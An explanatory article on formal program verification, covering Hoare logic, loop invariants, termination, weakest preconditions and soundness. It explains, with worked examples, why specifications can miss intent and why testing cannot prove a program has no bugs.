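# Formal program verification and whether a specification captures what was intended

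## What are a program, a specification and a proof of correctness?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee, on every input the specification allows. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. However, the proof doesn't show that the specification describes what people wanted from the program. Somebody has to express that intention formally, and if they get it wrong, a program proved correct may not do what people wanted.

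### Programs, states and specifications

A program is a written set of instructions for a computer. As it runs, it stores values in named variables. The program's state at a given moment consists of the values of all its variables. In a program with two variables, x and y, one possible state is x = 3 and y = 5. The instruction "add 1 to x" changes that state to x = 4 and y = 5. The input is the data the program receives at the start, and the output is the result it leaves at the end.

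An assertion is a statement about a state, such as "x is less than y", that is true of some states and false of others. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed describing a program's intended function with assertions about its variables. These would usually give general properties of the values and relations between them, rather than a particular value for each variable. In its simplest form, a specification consists of two assertions. The precondition must hold before the program starts, and the postcondition must hold when it stops.

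One short example is a routine for computing factorials by repeated addition, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in *Checking a large routine* (1949). (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.) Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, restates the routine for Why3, a modern verification tool. His precondition is that the input n is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result equals the factorial of n. Neither condition requires addition, so a routine that computed the factorial by multiplication would meet the same specification.

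The claim is that, for all n, if n is at least 0 when the routine starts, then the result is the factorial of n when it stops. Logicians use "for all" and "if, then" more strictly than people do in conversation.

A single counterexample refutes a "for all" claim. If there are no cases to consider, the claim is automatically true. For example, "every number in this list is even" is true of an empty list, because the list contains no odd numbers. The sorting example below depends on this rule about empty cases.

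An "if, then" claim is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The factorial routine's precondition is false for n = −3, so nothing the routine does with −3, even crashing, can breach the specification. If an author wrote the precondition by mistake as "n is greater than 5 and less than 3", no number would satisfy it, and every program would meet the specification, whatever its postcondition. Logicians call a claim vacuous when it holds only because its "if" part is never true.

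Hoare's 1969 claims about a program apply only if the program terminates, so a program that runs forever cannot violate them. Proving that a program stops requires a further argument.

### Proofs and proof assistants

A proof is a finite series of statements, each of which is either an axiom, accepted at the outset, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. It can cover infinitely many inputs because its statements can use letters that stand for any value. For example, suppose a program returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, by returning a if a is at least b and returning b otherwise. The postcondition is that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of the two.

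If a is at least b, the program returns a, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to a. If a is less than b, the program returns b, which is greater than a, at least b, and equal to b. Every pair of whole numbers falls into one of these two cases, so we have proved that the postcondition holds for all of them without running the program. Programs with loops are harder to prove correct because the number of steps varies with the input. Hoare's 1969 rules handle them.

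Proofs about programs grow long quickly. Hoare's own example, a division routine made of four assignments and a loop, took him twelve lines of formal proof, which he called "excessively tedious". Software now does much of this work. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq let people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and accept a proof only if every step obeys the rules of their logic. In Dafny, a programming language with a verifier attached, the programmer writes preconditions and postconditions beside the code and the verifier looks for the proof. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) estimated that faster computers and better algorithms had together improved automated proof about a trillion-fold in forty years. He called the calculation crude, but he thought that for verification researchers, using the tools had become easier than doing without them.

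### Sorting a list

Suppose somebody asks for a program to "sort a list" of numbers. That phrase is a requirement, a statement in ordinary language of an effect somebody wants. A programmer turns it into a specification with no precondition, since any list can go in, and with the postcondition that the output is in increasing order, meaning that each item is no greater than the next.

An ordinary sorting program, which returns 1, 3, 3 when given 3, 1, 3, meets this specification. But *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting specifications that do not match their requirements, points out that a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also meets it. An empty list has no neighbouring items, so no pair is out of order and the "for all" claim holds automatically. The proof contains no mistake, but the specification is too weak, meaning it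 allows wrong behaviour.

The specification lacks a clause about the items themselves. This clause should require that the output contain each value exactly as often as the input does. Requiring only that every item of the input appear in the output, and vice versa, would rule out the empty-list program, since its output for 3, 1, 3 contains no 3. But it would still allow a program that drops repeated items, since 1, 3 contains both of the values in 3, 1, 3.

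| Output for the input 3, 1, 3 | In increasing order? | Same values? | Each as often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty list) | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The empty-list program gives the right answer only for the empty list. The corrected specification covers all lists, and the list 3, 1, 3 is a counterexample, so a sound verifier cannot accept a proof that the program meets the specification.

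For lists of numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one output for each input, because the smallest number must come first, then the smallest of those that remain, and so on. A specification can just as easily be too strong, so that it rejects correct behaviour. If the programmer had required each item to be *less than* the next, instead of no greater, no output would satisfy both clauses for the input 3, 1, 3, because one 3 would have to be less than the other.

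### From intent to the running machine

The sorting program sits in the middle of a chain. The chain starts with the intent, which is what the people who want the program mean it to do before anyone writes anything formal, and ends with a machine executing instructions.

| Link | In the sorting example | Does a proof about the program cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to requirement | Somebody wants a list in order and asks for a program to "sort a list" | No |
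| Requirement to specification | "Sort a list" becomes a clause about order and a clause about counting | No |
| Specification to program | For every input, the code returns a list that satisfies both clauses | Yes |
| Program to running machine | A compiler translates the code and a processor executes it | No, the proof assumes it |

Hoare laid out most of this chain in 1969. He held that the most important property of a program is whether it does what its user intends, and he attached two conditions to proving it. Assertions must be able to describe the user's intentions rigorously, and the implementation of the programming language must obey the axioms that the proof relies on. He planned to meet the second condition by proving the compiler and the hardware correct too, so that only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results. He had no such plan for the first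 condition. In his retrospective forty years later, Hoare wrote that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification.

A verifier takes in a program and a specification and checks the program against the specification. As Amster and colleagues stress, it does not take in the requirement, so it cannot tell that "sort a list" meant keeping the items. Nor could a proof start from the intent instead, because a proof needs formal statements and nobody has yet put the intent into formal terms.

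At the other end of the chain, Turing's factorial routine shows how a true theorem can fail on a real machine. Turing claimed that the routine would leave the factorial of n in a certain line of the computer's store, provided that the factorial was less than 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), and he remarked that he had ignored this proviso. The factorial of 14 is about 87 billion, but the factorial of 15 is about 1.3 trillion, which exceeds the limit. For n = 15, the claim is still correct in ordinary arithmetic, but Turing's guarantee for the machine does not cover this case.

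Engineers use "verification" for checking whether a product meets its specification, and "validation" for checking whether the product, or the specification, is what people wanted. In the 1980s, the software engineer Barry Boehm described the distinction as building the product right versus building the right product. NASA makes the same distinction in its handbook for systems engineers, though it counts far more than proof as verification. For example, a pilot can verify that the controls in a cockpit mock-up are within reach by reaching for each one, and an inspector can verify by looking that a safety pin has the required red flag. NASA's validation testing puts the product into realistic conditions, with typical users, to find out whether it does what the customer intended. In formal verification, "verification" has the narrower meaning of proof, unless a writer says otherwise.

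The empty-list program passes verification against the weak specification, but it would fail validation as soon as a user gave it a list of numbers and got an empty list back. Errors in specifications are rarely so easy to notice, because most of them concern inputs that users seldom supply. Still, the example shows that a single trial run can expose a fault that remains despite a complete and correct proof, which is one reason to try out a program even after proving it correct.

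### Origins

People began to prove programs correct almost as soon as they had computers to run them on. Turing presented his factorial routine on 24 June 1949, at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC, an early computer. He compared checking a program with checking a long addition, which has to be done at one sitting because of the carries unless the total of each column is written down too. Turing wanted programmers to supply similar help by making assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, so that a checker could confirm each step separately. To show that the routine stops, the programmer would name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine halts. Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, finds in Turing's three pages the main concepts still used in program verification. The paper had little effect at the time, and it was printed with several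 transcription errors, which F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones corrected only in 1984. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, describes the American computer scientist Robert Floyd as rediscovering the idea in 1967. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* attached an assertion to every arrow of a flowchart and gave, for each type of command, the condition under which a true assertion on the way in guarantees a true one on the way out. If every command meets its condition, the assertion at the exit must be true whenever the program reaches it. Floyd traced the method of proof to ideas of Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He also foresaw that a machine might do most of the checking, with the programmer marking only the entrances and one point in each innermost loop. Two years later Hoare, who credited Floyd, applied the approach to the text of programs instead of flowcharts.

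## How does Hoare's logic prove a program correct?

Hoare opens his 1969 paper by claiming that, in principle, pure deduction from a program's text is enough to find out all its properties and everything that will follow from running it. To carry out such deductions, he needed a notation for claims about programs and rules for deriving new claims from old ones. Computer scientists now call the notation and rules together Hoare logic.

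### The triple

Hoare wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, then the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. If a program needed no precondition, he replaced P with "true", which holds in every state. Modern authors write {P} S {Q}, where S is the program, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. Cousot (1990), in *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs*, explains that the braces moved to mark the assertions as comments on the program. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, add that an author can then insert further assertions anywhere in the program text.

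An example of a Hoare triple is {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}. The sign := stands for assignment, which computes the value on the right and stores it in the variable on the left. A triple is a claim that can be false, such as {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 5}.

### The rules

The rule for assignment is an axiom, so it needs no earlier result to work from:

{P[x := t]} x := t {P}

Here t is any expression, and P[x := t] means the assertion P with t in place of every x. One of Leroy's examples is {1 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {1 ≤ x ≤ 10}. The precondition is the postcondition with x + 1 in place of x, and it simplifies to 0 ≤ x ≤ 9.

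The assignment axiom works backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition. After x := t, x has the value t had before the assignment, so whatever must be true of x afterwards must already be true of t. A forward rule is harder to get right. Concluding that x = t after x := t works for x := 5, but for x := x + 1 it gives x = x + 1, which is false of every number. The rule fails there because the x on the right refers to the old value, which the assignment has overwritten.

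Floyd's forward rule avoids the mistake by naming the old value. If 0 ≤ x ≤ y holds before x := x + 1, then afterwards there is some number x₀ such that x = x₀ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ y. The rule is correct, but each assignment adds another "there is some number" to the assertion. Hoare's axiom requires only substitution, and he pointed out that it is easy to check whether a piece of text fits the pattern. Apt and Olderog trace the axiom to J. King's PhD thesis, also from 1969.

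The rule of consequence lets a proof replace a precondition with anything that implies it, and a postcondition with anything it implies. Proofs use this rule to bring in facts of ordinary arithmetic. For example, {0 ≤ x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {1 ≤ x ≤ 10} implies {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x > 0}, because 3 lies between 0 and 9 and every number from 1 to 10 is positive.

Composition joins two commands that run one after the other. If {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, then {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} and {x = 4} y := 2·x {y = 8} together give {x = 3} x := x + 1; y := 2·x {y = 8}.

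That leaves loops. The command "while B do S" tests the condition B, runs S if B is true, and then tests B again, until B turns out false. Hoare's rule of iteration is:

If {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

An assertion P that meets this condition is a loop invariant. If P is true at the start and every pass through the loop leaves it true, it is true after any number of passes, including none. The loop stops only when B is false, so both P and "not B" hold when it stops. Leroy's example is a counter: {0 ≤ x ≤ 10} while x < 10 do x := x + 1 {0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and not x < 10}. The postcondition is true only if x is 10. A proof of fixed length can cover a loop of unknown length because it only has to reason about a single pass.

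Hoare's 1969 paper has no rule for "if B then S₁ else S₂", but later authors added one. To prove a postcondition for the whole command, one proves it for S₁ assuming that B is true, and for S₂ assuming that B is false. The earlier proof about the larger of two whole numbers used the same two cases.

### The division program

Hoare's own example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r, and all its variables hold non-negative whole numbers:

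```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

For x = 7 and y = 2, the program goes through these states:

| Moment | r | q | r + y·q | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 7 | 0 | 7 | yes |
| After one pass | 5 | 1 | 7 | yes |
| After two passes | 3 | 2 | 7 | yes |
| After three passes | 1 | 3 | 7 | no, so the loop stops |

Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 with remainder 1. The values of r and q change on every pass, but r + y·q is 7, the value of x, before and after each pass. The invariant is therefore x = r + y·q. It doesn't have to hold in the middle of a pass. In the first pass, after r := r − y but before q := 1 + q, r is 5 and q is still 0, so r + y·q is 5.

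Hoare wanted to prove that whenever the program stops, x = r + y·q and the remainder is smaller than the divisor. His proof runs as follows in modern notation:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = x + y·0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} | assignment |
| 3 | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y·0} | consequence, from 1 and 2 |
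| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | composition, from 4 and 3 |
| 6 | If x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) | arithmetic |
| 7 | {x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q)} r := r − y {x = r + y·(1 + q)} | assignment |
| 8 | {x = r + y·(1 + q)} q := 1 + q {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 9 | {x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q)} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {x = r + y·q} | composition, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | {x = r + y·q and y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {x = r + y·q} | consequence, from 6 and 9 |
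| 11 | {x = r + y·q} the while loop {not y ≤ r, and x = r + y·q} | iteration, from 10 |
| 12 | {true} the whole program {not y ≤ r, and x = r + y·q} | composition, from 5 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 5 prove that the invariant is true when the program reaches the loop. Lines 6 to 10 prove that one pass preserves it, and are easiest to follow backwards from the end of the pass. The invariant, x = r + y·q, must hold when the pass ends. Substituting 1 + q for q gives the precondition in line 8, and then substituting r − y for r gives the precondition in line 7.

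Line 6 shows that this last assertion follows from the invariant. Multiplying out y·(1 + q) gives y + y·q, so the right-hand side is (r − y) + y + y·q. The −y and +y cancel, which leaves r + y·q. In arithmetic without negative numbers, they are certain to cancel only if y is no greater than r, because otherwise r − y has no proper value. The loop runs its body only when y ≤ r, so the test supplies the fact that the algebra needs. (Hoare chose his axioms of arithmetic so that they would also hold for the limited range of numbers in a computer.)

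The proof does not refer to 7 or 2, so it holds for every x and y. Hoare described the property he had proved as necessary but not sufficient for the program's correctness. For example, a program that overwrote x and y could satisfy the postcondition without dividing anything.

### Programs that never stop

If x is 7 and y is 0, subtracting 0 from r leaves it at 7. The test 0 ≤ 7 is therefore always true, and the program never stops adding 1 to q. Yet line 12 covers this input, because its precondition is "true".

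The proof contains no mistake. A triple describes only the state in which a program finishes, and when y = 0 the program never finishes, so the triple holds. The invariant holds after every pass, since 7 = 7 + 0·q for any q. Cousot gives the extreme case, {true} while true do skip {Q}, where "skip" is a command that does nothing. This loop never finishes, so it meets every specification of this kind, whatever the postcondition Q.

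Such a triple expresses partial correctness, which means that the program gives a correct result whenever it stops. Total correctness means that the program also always stops. In *Variables et boucles*, Leroy (2021) writes total correctness with square brackets, as [P] S [Q].

Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates. He noted that a program may fail to finish because of an endless loop or because it exceeds a machine limit, such as storage or the range of numbers. Endless loops aside, he thought it was probably better to prove the conditional claim and have the machine give a warning when a program hit a limit. Cousot says the omission may have been regrettable, or may have been a simplification that helped the subject develop.

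To prove that a loop stops, one looks for a quantity that cannot decrease forever, as Turing and Floyd had both proposed. Apt and Olderog give a convenient form of the rule, which Susan Owicki and David Gries published in 1976. It adds two conditions to Hoare's rule of iteration. The invariant must imply that some whole-number expression t is at least 0, and every pass through the loop must make t smaller. If t starts at 7, there can be at most seven passes.

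In the division program, t can be r if y > 0 is added to the precondition. The invariant becomes "r ≥ 0, y > 0 and x = r + y·q". Each pass replaces r with r − y, which is smaller because y is positive, and r cannot become negative because a pass begins only when y ≤ r. In the example above, r goes from 7 to 5 to 3 to 1. If y is 0, r doesn't get smaller and the proof fails at that step, so trying to prove termination reveals the input that the partial-correctness proof allowed. Floyd's 1967 version of the example already required y to be positive.

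*Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1973) was the first paper to extend Hoare's system to total correctness. Its decreasing quantity can belong to any well-founded set, meaning an ordered set in which no sequence decreases forever, so it need not be a number. One of the paper's example programs finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers by subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. The decreasing quantity is the sum of the numbers. Starting from 12 and 8, the program reaches 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, and the sum falls from 20 to 12 to 8.

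### Weakest preconditions

The assignment axiom can be used to calculate a precondition from a postcondition. In 1975 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra extended this idea to whole programs. His weakest precondition, wp(S, Q), is true of exactly those starting states from which the program S is sure to stop in a state that satisfies Q. It is called the weakest because any other precondition with the same guarantee implies it.

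Take the program x := x + 1; y := 2·x and the postcondition y ≤ 10. The precondition x = 3 is enough to guarantee the result, and so is x ≤ 2, but both rule out starting values that would have worked. To find the weakest precondition, start with the last command and replace y with 2·x in the postcondition, which gives 2·x ≤ 10. Then replace x with x + 1, which gives 2·(x + 1) ≤ 10. For whole numbers, this means x ≤ 4. The general rules for these two steps are:

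wp(x := t, Q) = Q[x := t]

wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q))

According to Apt and Olderog, Dijkstra's approach differed from Hoare's in requiring total correctness and in starting with the postcondition alone. Dijkstra also insisted that programmers develop a program together with its proof, instead of trying to prove a finished program correct.

For a program without loops, weakest preconditions reduce the task to proving one formula, which states that the precondition the author wrote implies the weakest precondition. For a loop, Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition by joining with "or" the conditions under which the loop stops correctly after at most 0 passes, at most 1 pass, at most 2 passes, and so on. For "while x > 0 do x := x − 1" with the postcondition x = 0, and with x never negative, these conditions are x = 0, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 2 and so on. A person can see that they cover every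 non-negative number, but the formula written this way never ends.

### From an annotated program to formulas

Verification tools commonly get around the endless formula by having the programmer supply an invariant for each loop. For the division program, the programmer would write something like this:

```
requires y > 0
ensures  x = r + y·q and r < y

r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r
    invariant x = r + y·q
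    decreases r
do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

The invariant cuts the program into pieces that contain no loops: the part before the loop, a single pass, and the exit. The tool works backwards through each piece by substitution and produces a formula for it. Verifiers call these formulas verification conditions, and Leroy credits Floyd with formalizing them. Here they are:

| Purpose | Formula |
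|---|---|
| The invariant holds on entry | If y > 0, then x = x + y·0 |
| A pass preserves the invariant | If x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) |
| The postcondition holds on exit | If x = r + y·q and not y ≤ r, then x = r + y·q and r < y |
| A pass makes r smaller | If y > 0 and y ≤ r, then r − y < r |

The program never assigns to y, so y > 0 stays true throughout and the tool can use it in every formula. The formulas in the first two rows are essentially lines 1 and 6 of Hoare's proof. The other ten lines apply his rules mechanically or restate what the invariant already gives, and software can produce them.

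None of the formulas mentions assignments or loops, so a general-purpose solver can check the formulas without any rules specific to programs. The solver looks for values that would make a formula false, and if it can show that there are none, the formula holds. If the programmer had forgotten to write "requires y > 0", the solver could have found that y = 0 and r = 7 make the last formula false, since 7 − 0 is not less than 7.

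A failed check is harder to interpret than a successful one. The program or the specification may be wrong, or the invariant may leave out a fact that the proof needs. The solver may also have failed to prove a formula that is true.

### Why invariants are hard to find

Hoare's rule of iteration can be used to check an invariant, but it gives no method for finding one. A useful invariant has to be true on entry to the loop, remain true after every pass, and be strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. The assertion "true" is an invariant of every loop, but at the exit it establishes only that the loop condition B is false. In the division program, r = x is true on entry to the loop but false after the first pass if y is positive.

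An assertion can be true on every pass and still fail the check. When y is positive, q never exceeds x in the division program, so q ≤ x is a plausible invariant. The state x = 7, y = 2, r = 5, q = 7 satisfies both q ≤ x and the loop's test, but one more pass makes q equal to 8. The program never reaches this state, because x must equal r + y·q, which here is 19, but the assertion q ≤ x doesn't exclude it. If the programmer adds x = r + y·q and y > 0, the check succeeds. Since y ≤ r, x is at least y + y·q, or y·(1 + q), which is at least 1 + q. Much of the work of verifying loops is finding extra facts like these.

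There is a general recipe for an invariant, but it isn't much help in practice. For a loop and a postcondition Q, it takes the set of all states from which the loop, if it stops, stops with Q true. One pass from such a state leads to another such state, so membership of this set is an invariant. For the division loop, the recipe gives "y = 0, or x = r + y·q". The case y = 0 is included because the loop then never stops. But somebody has to understand what the loop does to find that short form. Apt and Olderog point out that logicians can always encode such sets as formulas of arithmetic, but that the formulas are unnatural. Finding simple invariants therefore became a central problem in program verification. David Gries's 1981 textbook offered heuristics for it, and researchers have since catalogued the ways of constructing invariants.

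### Soundness and relative completeness

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. The forward rule, by which x = t holds after every x := t, would be unsound. To prove a system sound, one defines what running a program does to the state, independently of the proof rules, and then checks each rule against this definition. Hoare and Peter Lauer did this in 1974 for the rules of partial correctness. Their result assumes that the arithmetic used in a proof is true, which in the division proof means lines 1 and 6. In lectures at the Collège de France, Leroy defined the triples both by rules and by program executions, and proved in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) that the two definitions agree.

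Such checks are worthwhile because experts do publish unsound rules. Apt and Olderog mention one from 1978, for the programming language Euclid, that was meant to adapt an already proved triple to a new postcondition.

Completeness is the converse of soundness and means that everything true can be proved. Hoare's rules for programs are not complete by themselves. For example, the triple {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1} is true, and the assignment axiom reduces it to 0 ≠ 1, but this is a fact about numbers, which rules about programs cannot prove. Adding axioms for arithmetic helps only partly, because a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936 implies that no proof system whose proofs a machine can check will prove all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods.

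In 1978 Stephen Cook separated this limitation from the quality of Hoare's rules. Suppose an oracle supplies any true statement of arithmetic on request, and the language of assertions is expressive, meaning that for any precondition and any program it can describe the states in which the program may finish. Then Hoare's rules prove every true partial-correctness triple about programs made of assignments, compositions and while loops. Logicians call this relative completeness. If someone cannot prove a true triple about such a program, the obstacle is the arithmetic or an assertion that nobody has found yet, not a missing rule about programs.

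Cook's theorem needed a correction in 1981, because his definition of what programs do let a newly declared variable start with the last value of an old one. As a result, some triples were true by his definition but impossible to prove. Edmund Clarke showed that, for certain richer programming languages, no Hoare logic can be both sound and relatively complete.

No algorithm can decide every formula about whole numbers that combines addition with multiplication of variables, and even the division program's invariant multiplies one variable by another. A solver handles the formulas in the table above easily, but it may run out of time on others that are also true.

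### From Hoare's rules to Dafny and Verus

Hoare listed many programming language features that his 1969 rules left out, and he and others spent the following years adding rules for them. In 1971 he published a rule for procedures that call themselves. To prove a triple about such a procedure, one may assume that the triple already holds for the calls inside it. He and M. Foley used this rule to prove his sorting program, Quicksort, correct. Their specification required the output to be in order and to be a rearrangement of the input. The weak sorting specification lacked the second requirement.

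Hoare expected pointers, among other features, to cause real difficulty. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a place in memory. Suppose that a and b are pointers, that the place b points to contains 5, and that a program stores 7 in the place a points to. If a and b hold the same address, b's place now contains 7, even though the command doesn't mention b. Arrays cause similar trouble. Apt and Olderog give the example a[a[2]] := 1, in a state where a[1] and a[2] are both 2. The command stores 1 in a[2], so a[a[2]] then means a[1], which is 2. Careless use of the assignment axiom would "prove" that a[a[2]] is 1.

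A proof could list every pair of pointers that must differ, but the list grows quickly. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds this requirement into its assertions. P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two disjoint parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. If {P} S {Q} holds, then so does {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}, provided that S does not assign to any variable in R. This lets someone prove a piece of code correct by considering only the memory it uses, because assertions about the rest of memory still hold after it runs. Leroy (2021), in *Program logics*, names separation logics as one of the conceptual advances since the 2000s, a period in which people also applied program logics to critical software.

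Verification tools developed alongside the theory. Around 2000, the LOOP project translated Java programs, with a precondition and postconditions written for each method, into statements that people then had to prove interactively in a proof assistant. Dafny instead sends its verification conditions to an automatic solver, and by default it also requires a proof that loops and recursive calls terminate. Verus does much the same for Rust programs. Rust's rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data already exclude many of the clashes between pointers that separation logic was designed to handle. Programmers using either tool still write most of the loop invariants themselves or have an AI system propose them.

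## Why can testing not show that a program has no bugs?

Hoare's proof of his division program took twelve lines and an invariant, whereas running the program on 7 and 2 takes an instant. Most programmers therefore rely on testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. In August 1969 Dijkstra argued in a working paper, *Structured programming*, that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

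### Dijkstra's argument

A claim that a program is correct covers every computation it can perform, and each input gives a different computation. Dijkstra thought there were far too many computations for anyone to demonstrate correctness by sampling them. He concluded that a proof should depend only on the program's text.

Dijkstra illustrated the argument with an example in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits). There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 million billion. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but he calculated that trying every pair would take more than 10,000 years.

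Faster machines haven't removed the problem. At a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's test would take about seven months. But modern processors multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs of them at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

Over its lifetime, the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications. Its users still needed all of them to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform. A programmer who writes x·y thinks of "the product", whatever the values of x and y.

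Dijkstra objected that treating the multiplier as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, may leave whole classes of critical multiplications untested. He argued that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the mechanism's internal structure into account, and that the same is true of programs.

Examining a program's code helps only if the program's structure keeps the reasoning short. Suppose a program consists of N commands of the form "if B then S₁ else S₂", one after another. Each command has two branches, so there are 2^N routes through the program. By Dijkstra's count, checking each route separately takes N steps per route, or N·2^N in all. Working out what each command achieves, whichever branch it takes, requires two steps per command, and combining the results takes another N, for a total of 3N. For 20 commands, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million.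 Hoare's rule of composition allows the same reduction, because the proof about each command uses only the assertions before and after it.

Dijkstra also pointed out that large programs need very reliable parts. If each of N components has probability p of being correct, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. With 1,000 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that probability is about 1 in 23,000. He admitted that he had tried his methods only on small programs and had no experimental evidence that they would work on large ones.

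### What a passed test proves

A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every input, so one failed test proves that it has a bug, but a passed test shows only that it works for that input. For example, a program that is supposed to compute x² but returns 2·x passes the tests x = 0 and x = 2, and fails at x = 3. Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem, because for any finite list of tests, somebody could write a program that looks up the right answers to those tests in a table and returns nonsense for every other input.

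Passing tests can prove a claim about a program if they cover every possible input. A circuit with three yes-or-no inputs, for example, has only eight cases to test. In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Brucker accepts that a complete test would give as much confidence as a formal proof. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* suggests narrowing the claim until it is small enough to test completely. A function that handles dates might need to work only within 10,000 years of today, which leaves about 7 million dates to try. Testing each date once is enough only if the result depends on nothing else. If it also depends on earlier calls or the computer's clock, there are more cases to cover.

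Passing tests can also prove a program correct when a separate argument connects the untested inputs to the tested ones. The newsletter essay describes dividing the inputs into classes, proving that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then testing one member of each class. Algebra sometimes provides the argument. Suppose reading a program's code establishes that its result is always a·n² + b·n + c for some fixed a, b and c, and the specification requires n·(n + 1)/2. Two formulas of this kind that agree at three different values of n agree everywhere, so passing tests at 0, 1 and 2 prove the program correct for every n. Dijkstra's argument allows for such cases because the tester has had to read the program.

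Without such an argument, testers need some other way to decide when to stop. Test adequacy theory studies rules for this, such as a rule that the tests must take every branch of the program at least once. Here is a program for which that rule is not enough:

```
if a > 0 then x := 0 else x := 1;
if b > 0 then y := 10 / x else y := 0
```

Testing a = 1, b = 0 and then a = 0, b = 1 runs all four branches without an error. But if a and b are both 1, the program divides by zero. A stricter rule could require a test for every route, but then the number of tests may double with each additional "if". Even tests that meet that rule could miss the error in the program that returns 2·x instead of x², which has only one route and gives the right answer at x = 2. Adequacy rules help find untested parts of a program, but meeting one doesn't prove that the program is correct.

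### How much testing a low failure rate requires

People who can't prove that a program never fails may settle for showing that it rarely does. Suppose each test is an independent random draw from the inputs the program will receive in real use, and the program fails each test with probability p. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because a higher failure rate would make n straight passes even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 passes, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 330.

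The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the case against such testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion missions of 10 hours each, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. They then calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure if the system exactly met the target:

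| Copies of the system on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli noted that cost rarely allows more than 10 copies, and that a good estimate would take even more time because it needs more than one failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to this program and five others. Even if the trends continued to the target failure rate, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

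The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers working separately may still make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out such failures at the level required, because a century of testing would most likely miss a joint failure that happens once in 10 million hours.

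The figures depend on how often a system receives input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month, testers who can try ten a second could expect to reach the first failure in 16 days. They set such cases aside because a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case.

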